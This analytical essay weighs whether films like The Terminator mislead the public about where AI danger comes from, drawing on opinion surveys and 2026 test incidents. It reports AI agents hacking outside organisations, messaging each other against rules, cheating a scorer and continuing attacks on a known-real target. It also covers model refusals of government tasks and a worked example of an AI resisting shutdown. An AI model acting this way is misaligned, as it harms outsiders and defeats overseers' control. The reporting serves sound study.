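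Yet Detrow also drew a lesson from the film, that an AI with too much power will seize control and come to kill people. He gave no example of a drone that had turned on its own side. Drones are real weapons with a military purpose, but the idea that they would rebel came from the film, and that is the claim that most needs evidence from outside fiction.

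## Whom the public expects dangerous AI to come from

In 2018, Americans ranked the armed forces near the top of the organisations they trusted to build AI. If stories in which dangerous AI comes from the military governed what people expect, the armed forces should have ranked near the bottom. For *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), YouGov asked 2,000 adults between 6 and 14 June 2018 how much confidence they had in various organisations "to develop AI in the best interests of the public". Each person rated five organisations chosen at random from a longer list, so roughly 600 to 700 people rated each one.

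| Organisation | A great deal of confidence | A great deal or a fair amount | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 14% | 50% | 13% |
| US military | 17% | 49% | 14% |
| Technology companies | 10% | 44% | 15% |
| National Security Agency | 10% | 38% | 23% |
| CIA | 8% | 35% | 26% |
| NATO | 4% | 30% | 23% |
| US civilian government | 6% | 30% | 24% |
| Facebook | 4% | 19% | 41% |

Confidence in the military and in universities was about equal. The military's five-point lead over technology companies could be due to chance, but its 20-point lead over the civilian government is far too large for that. More people had "a great deal" of confidence in the military than in any other organisation on the list.

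These ratings may have little to do with AI. Zhang and Dafoe mention a 2016 Pew Research Center survey in which an overwhelming majority of Americans trusted the military and scientists to act in the public interest, while 73% had little or no confidence in elected officials. That order is much the same as in the AI ratings, although the Pew survey was not about who should build AI. NATO, also a military organisation, was rated no higher than the civilian government, so people seem to have been rating their own armed forces rather than soldiers in general.

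The same survey included two dangers that resemble stories in which dangerous AI comes from the military. One was an arms race in which America and China deploy military AI they cannot fully control, with a risk of "rapid, automated escalation involving cyber and nuclear weapons". The other was a failure of AI in the military or in vital infrastructure that kills at least a tenth of humanity. People thought both less likely to affect large numbers of Americans within ten years than surveillance, cyberattacks, fake content online or the misuse of personal data. But they rated the arms race and similar problems only about 7% less likely than those everyday dangers, and the catastrophic failure only about another 5% below that. Either many people took the catastrophe quite seriously or they did not distinguish much between the items.

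People who worked on AI were warier of the military. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, found that they had relatively little trust in militaries to shape AI in the public interest. Distrust of military AI was therefore not limited to people who knew the technology only from films.

### Companies, governments and foreign attackers

More recently, pollsters have tended to ask about particular uses of AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey with Bentley University in which 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, 20% did, and 41% had no trust at all. These figures aren't comparable with the 44% who had confidence in technology companies in 2018, because "businesses" includes every shop and insurer that uses AI, and most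 of them will never build AI themselves.

Trust in the federal government is no higher. In March, Morning Consult surveyed about 2,200 people for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that campaigns for rules on AI. About a quarter trusted the government a great deal or a fair amount to use AI surveillance tools "without abusing them or violating Americans' rights", and three in five had little trust or none. The question mentions abuse, which probably makes the result look worse. In the same survey, 73% thought a military AI system should need a human operator's approval before killing a target.

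*The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted between 19 and 23 March, found that 51% opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36% supported it. Those born from 1997 to 2008 opposed it by 69% to 24%, while those born from 1928 to 1945 supported it by 47% to 32%. Concern about AI in general varied much less with age. The oldest group were between 38 and 56 when *The Terminator* came out, and the youngest were not yet born. This fits poorly with the idea that the film taught its first audiences to fear military computers, though young people often know the plot second-hand and may distrust the armed forces for reasons unrelated to AI.

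When people have to choose between a company and the military, more side with the company. In February, ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank partly funded by technology companies, asked whether AI companies should be able to restrict how others use their technology, including for autonomous weapons. 53% said yes, and 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. A YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist*, taken from 6 to 9 March, also found more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI tools. Americans had confidence in the military as a developer of AI in 2018, but in 2026 many did not want to leave its uses of AI entirely to the military. Their opinions may not have changed, since they could have held both views all along.

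The recent survey question that comes closest to asking where the danger will come from is about foreign governments. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 87% of Americans think it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments will use AI to attack the United States within the next two decades, and 43% think it very likely. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). It ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that wants America to stay ahead of its rivals in AI and so has an interest in the answer.

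An attack of this kind would be misuse, because the AI would be doing what a hostile government wanted. The AI would come from a military, or at least a state, but it would not rebel. Gallup also named foreign governments in its question, so people did not come up with them on their own. If it had asked about criminals or technology companies in the same way, most people might have thought those attacks likely too.

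### Which dangers people expect

Job losses are the danger pollsters ask about most regularly, and large majorities expect them. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, 79% said AI would reduce the number of American jobs over the next ten years. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% thought AI was likely to reduce job opportunities. Yet only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete.

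The 87% figure for a foreign attack and the 79% figure for job losses don't show that Americans expect an attack more, because "at least somewhat likely" is easier to agree to than a flat prediction, and the questions cover different periods. Separate questions like these also can't establish which danger people would name first. To find that out, a pollster would have to let people answer in their own words before mentioning any dangers.

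The AI Policy Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Voters of both parties said that companies should build the most powerful systems only if people could shut them down and keep them under control. When respondents had to choose, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. These answers show that voters want human control over AI, but not whether they expect an AI to resist being shut down.

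For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts how likely short statements about the future of AI were to come true within ten years. Each participant rated 15 statements from a set of 71. On average, the experts thought the statements more likely to come true than the public did. But the public thought "AI will destroy humanity" and "AI can no longer be controlled by humans" more likely than the experts did.

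This looks like the influence of science fiction, but part of it may come from how people use a rating scale. The public's average ratings were closer together than the experts'. If people rate most statements near the middle, they will appear to fear whatever the experts consider most improbable. The public also rated the statement that AI will lead to loneliness higher than the experts did, and loneliness is not what *The Terminator* is about. The statement "AI considers humans as a threat" does describe Skynet, the AI in that film, but statements like it don't specify who built the AI or why.

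### What people have against autonomous weapons

People who oppose autonomous weapons already know that the armed forces will use them, so asking what they think will go wrong is a more direct test. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) asked 999 American adults to judge a commander's choice. In the scenario, a United Nations force has found what may be an insurgent training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander can send a drone whose pilot chooses the target remotely, or one whose program chooses it without further human input. Either might mistake civilians for insurgents.

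When people were told nothing about the risk of hitting the wrong people, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it were about twice as high among those told that both drones carried the same risk. Telling people that the autonomous drone's risk was modestly lower multiplied the odds by another ten. Applied to the original 7%, these figures imply support of about 13% with equal risk and roughly 60% with the modestly lower risk. A much larger advantage in accuracy made little further difference.

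People evidently assume that a machine will make more mistakes than a person. In a separate sample of 300, people guessed on average that the autonomous drone had a 55% risk of misidentifying the target and the piloted one 37%. Most of the people who chose the piloted drone when they were given no risk figures also gave reasons of this kind. One wrote that a real person "could probably better identify innocent civilians".

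Responsibility mattered less to people's choice of drone than campaigners might expect. Among people who read that the risks were equal, those who also read that officers would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57% thought it harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but they were no less likely than the others to choose it.

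The results on dignity are mixed. A month after the experiment, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 836 of the participants, for example, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether a machine that executed prisoners would violate their dignity. People with stronger concerns of this kind were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, though many set the concerns aside when it was more accurate. Among the 1,037, 41% considered death by a computer program less ethical than death by a pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. Perhaps people object to the machine making the decision for reasons unrelated to the victim's dignity.

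Their answers may depend on how pollsters ask. Rosendorf and colleagues also cite a 2020 survey by Ipsos, which has polled on the subject for Human Rights Watch, a supporter of a ban. About 66% of opponents in that survey said such weapons would "cross a moral line", and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. People may well agree with a moral objection when a pollster suggests it, even if they would mention accidents first when answering in their own words.

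Rosendorf and colleagues suggest that popular culture full of robot apocalypses may contribute to the belief that autonomous weapons are unreliable, but they did not test this. Their main result suggests that few participants feared a rebellion like Skynet's. A lower rate of mistaken targets was enough to change the majority's choice, though it would not reassure someone who expected the weapon to turn on its owners. However, the scenario involved a single drone on a single mission, where a rebellion would seem far-fetched to almost anyone. People might answer differently about a computer in charge of nuclear missiles.

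Horowitz and Carpenter also disagreed in 2016 about the importance of context. Human Rights Watch had argued that autonomous weapons might violate the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war that appeals to "the dictates of the public conscience". Horowitz found that respondents became less opposed when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons offended the public conscience.

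Carpenter argued on Duck of Minerva that Horowitz had measured something other than public conscience. Some people will accept torture if a pollster tells them that it works and that a bomb is about to go off, she wrote, but this does not make it acceptable to their consciences. She preferred to ask a neutral question and let people explain their answers. In her survey, supporters of autonomous weapons mostly wanted to protect American forces, while opponents tended to give moral reasons, along with "some pragmatic dystopian fears". Horowitz replied that most people know little about these weapons, so a neutral question captures only a first reaction, which politicians and campaigners will then try to change. He had left out scenarios in which the weapons performed worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know whether favorable information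 could change their minds.

Carpenter and Horowitz were partly answering different questions. Carpenter was right about people's initial views. In Horowitz's own survey, 48% of people who received no context opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them. Gallup's figures nine years later were almost the same, at 48% and 39%, despite a different sample and different wording. But Horowitz was right that this opposition weakens easily. When Gallup asked people to suppose that other countries had developed such weapons first, 53% supported American development and 32% opposed it. Many people evidently worry more about a foreign army with autonomous weapons than about their own army having them.

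### The question that would settle it

None of these questions is about where people think a dangerous AI would come from, though a pollster may have asked that elsewhere. Trust in developers is a poor substitute, because confidence that an organisation will act "in the best interests of the public" is mostly a judgement of its motives and competence. Someone might trust American generals completely and still think their AI would be the most dangerous in the world because they have missiles, or despise Facebook but think it incapable of building a dangerous AI.

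The films don't even give a reason to expect the distrust this section first looked for. General Brewster in *Terminator 3* is not a villain, and a viewer could accept the whole plot and still trust officers like him, while concluding that nobody should give a computer control of nuclear weapons.

A better question would ask about the origin directly:

> Suppose that, within the next 20 years, an AI system causes the deaths of at least a million people. Who do you think is most likely to have built it?

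Interviewers should record the first answer in the person's own words. They could then offer a list in random order: a technology company, the armed forces of the person's own country, another country's armed forces, a civilian government agency, a university, a criminal or terrorist group, or someone working alone. Three more questions would cover what the first leaves out:

- Whom would they have built it for?
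- Would the AI be doing what the people in charge of it wanted, or acting against their wishes?
- How likely is it that something like this will happen at all?

The question about the customer is needed because a pollster who asked only about the builder would classify even a perfect summary of *Terminator 2* under "technology company". The question about the AI's behaviour separates misuse from loss of control. Engagious (2026), a firm that tested messages about AI on focus groups in July and August, similarly distinguished between people causing catastrophic harm with AI, people using it to gain control over others, and AI becoming a threat by itself. The last question separates what people imagine from what they expect.

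Someone whose expectations followed *Terminator 2* would answer that a company built the AI for her country's armed forces and that it acted against their wishes. Someone worried about a Chinese attack would name another country's armed forces and say that the AI was following orders. If few people gave the *Terminator* answer, it would be hard to defend the claim that films have taught the public where to expect danger. Even if many did, the pollster would need the experiment with Reese's re-recorded speech to find out whether the idea came from films. It could also have come from the news, particularly after the summer of 2026, when people were already using the name Skynet for a system that a company had built for itself.

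## Where real AI incidents have come from

The system behind "Skynet Day" was mainly a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It had no military or other customers, and it attacked another company during a test. Several other AI companies then disclosed that their own models had also broken into outsiders' computers during tests. In all these tests, the AI did something its makers did not want. Over the same months, the American military was using commercial AI in real operations, where it mostly did what its users asked. The military was also fighting one of its AI suppliers in court over limits on that use.

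### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. OpenAI (2026) explained, when it admitted responsibility for the attack on 21 July, that it had left off the safeguards that stop its released models from hacking because it wanted to estimate the most the tested models could do. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no direct access to the internet. Their test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 exercises in which a model must attack a piece of software to obtain a hidden answer.

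OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the exercises, and some exercises may have been impossible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its agents (separate copies of a model, each with its own exercise) rarely gave up, even when an exercise was hopeless. They began leaving one another messages, which OpenAI had not allowed, and 93% of the exercises they discussed during the incident were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some agents got onto the internet and searched for solutions on other companies' computers, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but that the goal was still a solution.

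Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. They had read that an answer counted only if the model had reached it in the intended way. OpenAI's own scoring program didn't check how the model had reached an answer, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have raised the agents' scores.

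The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, although OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm three days later.

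OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related failure in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counted several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Unlike Skynet's operators, who notice the danger and panic, OpenAI's did not recognise the danger for weeks.

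This was a loss of control in the broad sense but not in the strict sense used by Bengio and colleagues, because OpenAI was able to end it. The company stopped the tests, deactivated and encrypted the main model, and cut off researchers' access. It still called the incident a "warning shot" because the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

### The tests that Irregular ran

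OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to search its own records. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

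All six runs took place in tests with Irregular, an outside company that supplies and helps run security exercises. In each, Claude's task was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a secret. Claude was told that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. In fact it did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other.

Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

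- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published booby-trapped software that ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose passwords it then used. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
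- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one. Later it concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Anthropic describes these incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and set-up around a model. This description is reasonable for the second and third cases, but harder to accept for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after recognising that its target was a real company. Anthropic has an interest in the milder reading, though it published the evidence against that reading and was arranging for METR to review the transcripts. Either way, nobody at Anthropic wanted Claude to attack real organisations, so the incidents count as loss of control in the broad sense.

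These incidents most resemble the film *WarGames*, in which a computer also fails to distinguish a game from the real thing. The film is roughly right about how the machine becomes dangerous, but its computer comes from the military, unlike the AI systems in these incidents.

Meta's case became public in early August. One of its models had hacked another company during security testing after a configuration error gave the model internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person familiar with the matter who said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Irregular was Meta's testing partner too.

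Google's incidents happened in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, but became public after the others. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a press report that Google's model, Gemini, had hacked three companies in a test that Irregular ran, and that Google had confirmed the hacks.

The disclosures from Anthropic, Meta and Google are not fully independent evidence, because a single contractor took part in all of their tests and the same kind of mistake explains at least the Anthropic and Meta cases. In these tests, people had also told the models to hack into something. The incidents show that a model given such a task may go beyond the limits of the exercise, but they give little indication of how often a model doing ordinary work, such as someone's accounts, would attack an outsider.

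### What armed forces do with commercial models

The American military buys AI from some of the same companies. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American firms signed contracts with the Department of Defense worth up to 200 million dollars each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The department reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. By 1 May 2026, the department had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Axios' *AI+ Government* quoted the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use".

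Most of what is known about particular operations comes from press reports. An earlier briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) mentions reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon about it. Claude also reportedly supported American strikes on Iran. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* explains that the data company Palantir had built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which helps commanders identify targets during a battle. These accounts do not show how much any decision depended on Claude.

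All of this is intended use. If Claude helped an analyst find a target that a missile then hit, the AI did what its operators wanted, whether or not the strike was right. If the target turned out to be a school, the cause might be a bad recommendation, a careless officer or a crime, but none of these would be an AI turning on its operators.

The same distinction applies in Ukraine, where AI is taking over more of the drone flying, as Scott Detrow said on NPR. A drone is not an autonomous weapon if its software only steers it to a target its pilot has chosen. Even a drone that chose its own targets would still be under control as long as it struck the kind of target its operators intended. Russian soldiers have good reason to fear such a drone even if it never rebels.

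Money helps to explain why armed forces now buy these models rather than make them. In the 1950s, IBM's computer business depended heavily on military orders. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than 47 billion dollars a year. A 200-million-dollar contract would be less than half of one per cent of that, even if the Pentagon paid it all in a single year. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, which a company with that much revenue can afford to do.

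### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon about using Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, broke down in September 2025 over what the military could do with Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

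On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon applied it in March under two laws, and Anthropic sued over both. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one use of the label, ruling that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon could still remove Claude from its systems.

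On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had stretched a law aimed at hostile foreigners to cover every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk. He also said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

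Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that present models are not reliable enough and would endanger American soldiers and civilians. Most people who preferred the piloted drone in the experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues similarly worried about mistakes. The Pentagon feared that Claude would do too little. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's opinion on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Neither side based its case on a fear that Claude would seize weapons.

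The court also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that Anthropic later resolved these problems. The firm adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, send it updates.

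Those refusals are the closest thing to disobedience in this military record. The Pentagon's lawyers worried that a system might switch itself off, which is the opposite of the problem in the films, where Skynet's operators cannot switch it off. Their deeper complaint was about the supplier. Michael objected that the company's "policy preference" was "baked into the model", so the dispute was between two groups of people over who controls a machine.

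### The cases side by side

| Case | Maker | Purpose | Turn | Means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI | Measuring hacking ability | Agents attacked outsiders to cheat on a test | Hacking skill, and internet access that they obtained themselves |
| Three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Measuring hacking ability | Models treated real systems as part of an exercise | Hacking skill, and internet access left open by mistake |
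| One company, disclosed August 2026 | Meta | Security testing | Model attacked a real company; reasons unclear | Hacking skill, and internet access left open by mistake |
| Three companies, May 2026 | Google | A test run by Irregular | Model attacked real companies; reasons unclear | Hacking skill; source of internet access unclear |
| Strikes on Iran, 2026 | Anthropic, with Palantir | Battlefield intelligence | None reported | The armed forces' own weapons |

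In the first four rows, a company built the system and lost control of it during tests run by the company or a contractor. OpenAI traces some of its agents' habits to training, where it found that cheating and unauthorised messages became more common during one run. Armed forces and weapons appear only in the last row, where the forces used a commercial model that someone else had adapted for them. The systems that acted against outsiders had nothing more dangerous than a network connection.

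Companies are also the most common makers of dangerous AI in film, so the films resemble this record more than their reputation suggests. Few show a machine escaping during a test. *Ex Machina* does, but Nathan designed that test to see whether the machine could escape.

However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had agreements with the Pentagon at some point in 2026, much as Cyberdyne does in *Terminator 2*. Nobody has shown that a model that failed one of these tests was later used in a military system. But behavior a model learned in training could persist after the company sold it, and the customer would have to check for it.

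The record has large gaps because it depends mainly on companies choosing to search their files and publish what they find. Anthropic began its search only because OpenAI had gone public first. Meta confirmed its case after a news site had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, although its agents had been misusing its systems since May. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped from tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such cases systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

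Armed forces have stronger reasons than AI companies to keep incidents quiet. A company that admits to a breach loses some reputation, but a military that admits its targeting software went wrong may show an enemy how to make it happen again. Some of the best evidence about NORAD's 1979 false alarm became public only when the government declassified documents long afterwards. If an AI system ignored its orders during the war with Iran, the people who know may be unable to say so for decades. The lack of military incidents in the record is therefore weak evidence that none happened.

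Even a complete list of incidents would be a poor guide to the worst case. It would show where failures are frequent, which is likely to be where people run hundreds of thousands of tests with the safeguards off. But a catastrophe also requires a system capable of causing one. A military system could work perfectly for thirty years, never appearing on the list, and then do more damage in a single failure than all the listed breaches combined.

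## The case that the stories mislead

People who say science fiction misleads the public about AI disagree about how dangerous AI is. Some, such as the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, think advanced AI could kill everyone and complain that films make this fear look silly. Others think talk of extinction is overblown and complain that films make people take it seriously. Films could have both effects, though probably on different viewers.

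Between them, critics argue that science fiction leads people to treat stories as evidence, look for danger in the wrong place, expect it to start in the wrong way, dismiss real warnings that resemble a film, and neglect the harm AI already does.

Much of the published case rests on expert opinion. The Royal Society's 2018 report with the Leverhulme Centre came out of four workshops with more than 150 specialists and is, by its own account, not a systematic review of research. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics in the summer of 2020. They conclude that the dominant stories "distract and mislead" the public. Like the Royal Society project, theirs did not measure an audience, and they acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about the stories, not the stories themselves.

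### Treating a story as evidence

In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky wrote that when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. He complained that they used the films as precedents, as if the events had taken place on another planet much like Earth, though he didn't think they believed the films were true. They would respond to "suppose we build a very smart AI" by asking if that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

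He called this generalisation from fictional evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a reference entry by Vladimir Nesov and others, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented and selected for a work of fiction. Yudkowsky admits to doing it himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much cleverer, someone pointed to a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who has such a link and doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky objected indignantly that the man had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was arguing about an injury to a fictional character.

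His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Writers choose events because they make a good story. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who points out that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, although this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots.
2. A writer has to pick one course of events and fill it with detail. No novelist can give the hero a titanium sword with 30% probability and a crowbar with 20%.
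3. Each added detail makes the events easier to picture and the whole sequence less probable.
4. A short label, such as "Skynet", then hides how many details there are.

Some invented numbers make the third step clearer. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a government will give an AI control of its nuclear weapons in the next fifty years. If that happens, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the AI will come to resist being switched off. If both things happen, suppose there is a 0.1 chance that it will fire the weapons at people. The probability of the whole story is

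0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006,

or six in a thousand. The handover alone is fifty times as likely as the handover followed by the war. The longer version may still feel more likely, because each event gives a reason for the next. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

The low probability of any one story is no reason to feel safe, though. If there were fifty different stories of AI disaster, each with a probability of 0.006 and no two of which could both happen, the chance that one of them would come true would be 0.3. A person who concludes that AI is harmless because Skynet is improbable is also treating one film as if it covered all the possibilities.

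Yudkowsky makes a related point with information theory, in which one bit of evidence doubles the odds on a claim. As an illustration, he treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about one to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence the odds are one to four, a probability of 20%. Another seven bits would raise that to about 97%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the idea worth discussing, and somebody who opens a conversation with "Will it be like *The Matrix*?" is discussing it without that evidence.

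The best reply is that a story can suggest a possibility without being evidence for it, and people can then examine that possibility on other grounds. Yudkowsky would answer that screenwriters shouldn't be the ones choosing which possibilities get examined. He is surely right about humans in pods, which is a very specific idea. His answer is weaker against a simple idea, such as a machine that resists being switched off, because it takes far less evidence to single out and researchers can argue for it without mentioning a film.

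It is less clear how often people commit the fallacy. Yudkowsky cites his own conversations and laboratory findings that even a glimpse of a word can shift people's estimates of probability. But when Young and Carpenter reminded Americans of killer-robot films, it did not significantly change their opinions on autonomous weapons, and most of the Budapest students thought the full film disaster improbable. These studies measured beliefs, so they don't fully test Yudkowsky's complaint that a film affects which questions people ask. *The Matrix* brings to mind a war between two sides, so people ask who would win rather than how many kinds of mind an engineer could build, or how much depends on the way the first one is set up.

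Some critics also argue that fiction has misled the people who warn about AI. Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, argues that the idea of machines usurping humanity came from fiction that scientists took literally. Her main example is the British mathematician Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control one day, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). Butler's book is a satire. Its characters quarrel at length over whether to spare a mangle that washerwomen use, then destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler later explained that he was making fun of a bad analogy.

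Heffernan is right that a joke about a mangle proves nothing, but in the passage she quotes, Turing also gave reasons. He said that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Those reasons may be poor, but their merit doesn't depend on Butler. Neither the source of an idea nor a frightening film about it settles whether the idea is true.

### Watching the generals

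One charge is that the stories mislead audiences about where dangerous AI comes from, teaching them to suspect the military and overlook companies. This assumes that stories mostly put the danger in the armed forces, that the real danger is mostly elsewhere, and that viewers' suspicions follow the stories. The record of incidents gives some support to the second assumption. The evidence goes against the other two. Companies make the AI in more of the influential films than armed forces do, and in 2018 Americans showed no special distrust of their own military as a developer of AI.

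Some of the academics Chubb and colleagues interviewed made a better version of this complaint. They said science fiction often doesn't show designers, programmers and operators, so the audience sees only humans against a machine. One worried about moral responsibility, because people in organisations already excuse their decisions by saying the computer won't let them do anything else. A viewer who never finds out who ordered Skynet, or who signed the contract, can blame only Skynet. This complaint does fit the many films that identify no maker.

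Another interviewee predicted that the future would be "more like Google than like *The Terminator*", and explained that putting everything into robot bodies would be hard and pointless, so the remark was at least partly about bodies. Others spoke more directly about who makes AI, naming Amazon, Facebook, Google, Apple and Microsoft. One feared "dumb AI" in the hands of powerful people who want to make a great deal of money.

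The usual reply, that plenty of films blame companies, only partly answers this argument. Those films blame a company when its robot goes on a rampage, whereas the interviewees worried about products that work as the company intends, for example by collecting personal data or holding people's attention. An origin story about such a product would have a maker, a purpose and means, but no turn, and it would be hard to film. Audiences may therefore have learned to suspect companies but still expect the wrong kind of harm.

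Even so, this is the weakest of the five charges where it concerns the military. The critics' remedy could also do some damage, because a public that watched only the companies would pay little attention to their customers, some of which are militaries.

### Consciousness, hatred and metal bodies

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* mocks newspaper articles that illustrate a warning from Stephen Hawking with an armed, evil-looking robot. It says such articles sum up the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about, because they combine three mistaken ideas about what the danger depends on: machines becoming conscious, machines becoming evil, and robots.

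The alternative view comes largely from Bostrom and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell as saying that his main concern is the ability to make high-quality decisions, "not spooky emergent consciousness". By quality he means how well an action is expected to score on a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. The designer presumably supplies the rule, and may get it wrong because human values are so hard to write down. Russell adds that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire resources.

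That preference sounds like an instinct, but it follows from arithmetic. Take Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that wants only to make paper clips, and give it some invented numbers. If it lets the factory manager switch it off tonight, it will have made one million clips. If it tries to stop him, it has a 50% chance of succeeding and going on to make 100 million, and a 50% chance of failing and ending with the same one million. The expected total if it resists is

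0.5 × 100 million + 0.5 × 1 million = 50.5 million,

so it resists. It isn't afraid of dying and has nothing against the manager. The result does depend on assumptions, chiefly that the system plans that far ahead and that its designers gave no points for letting people switch it off.

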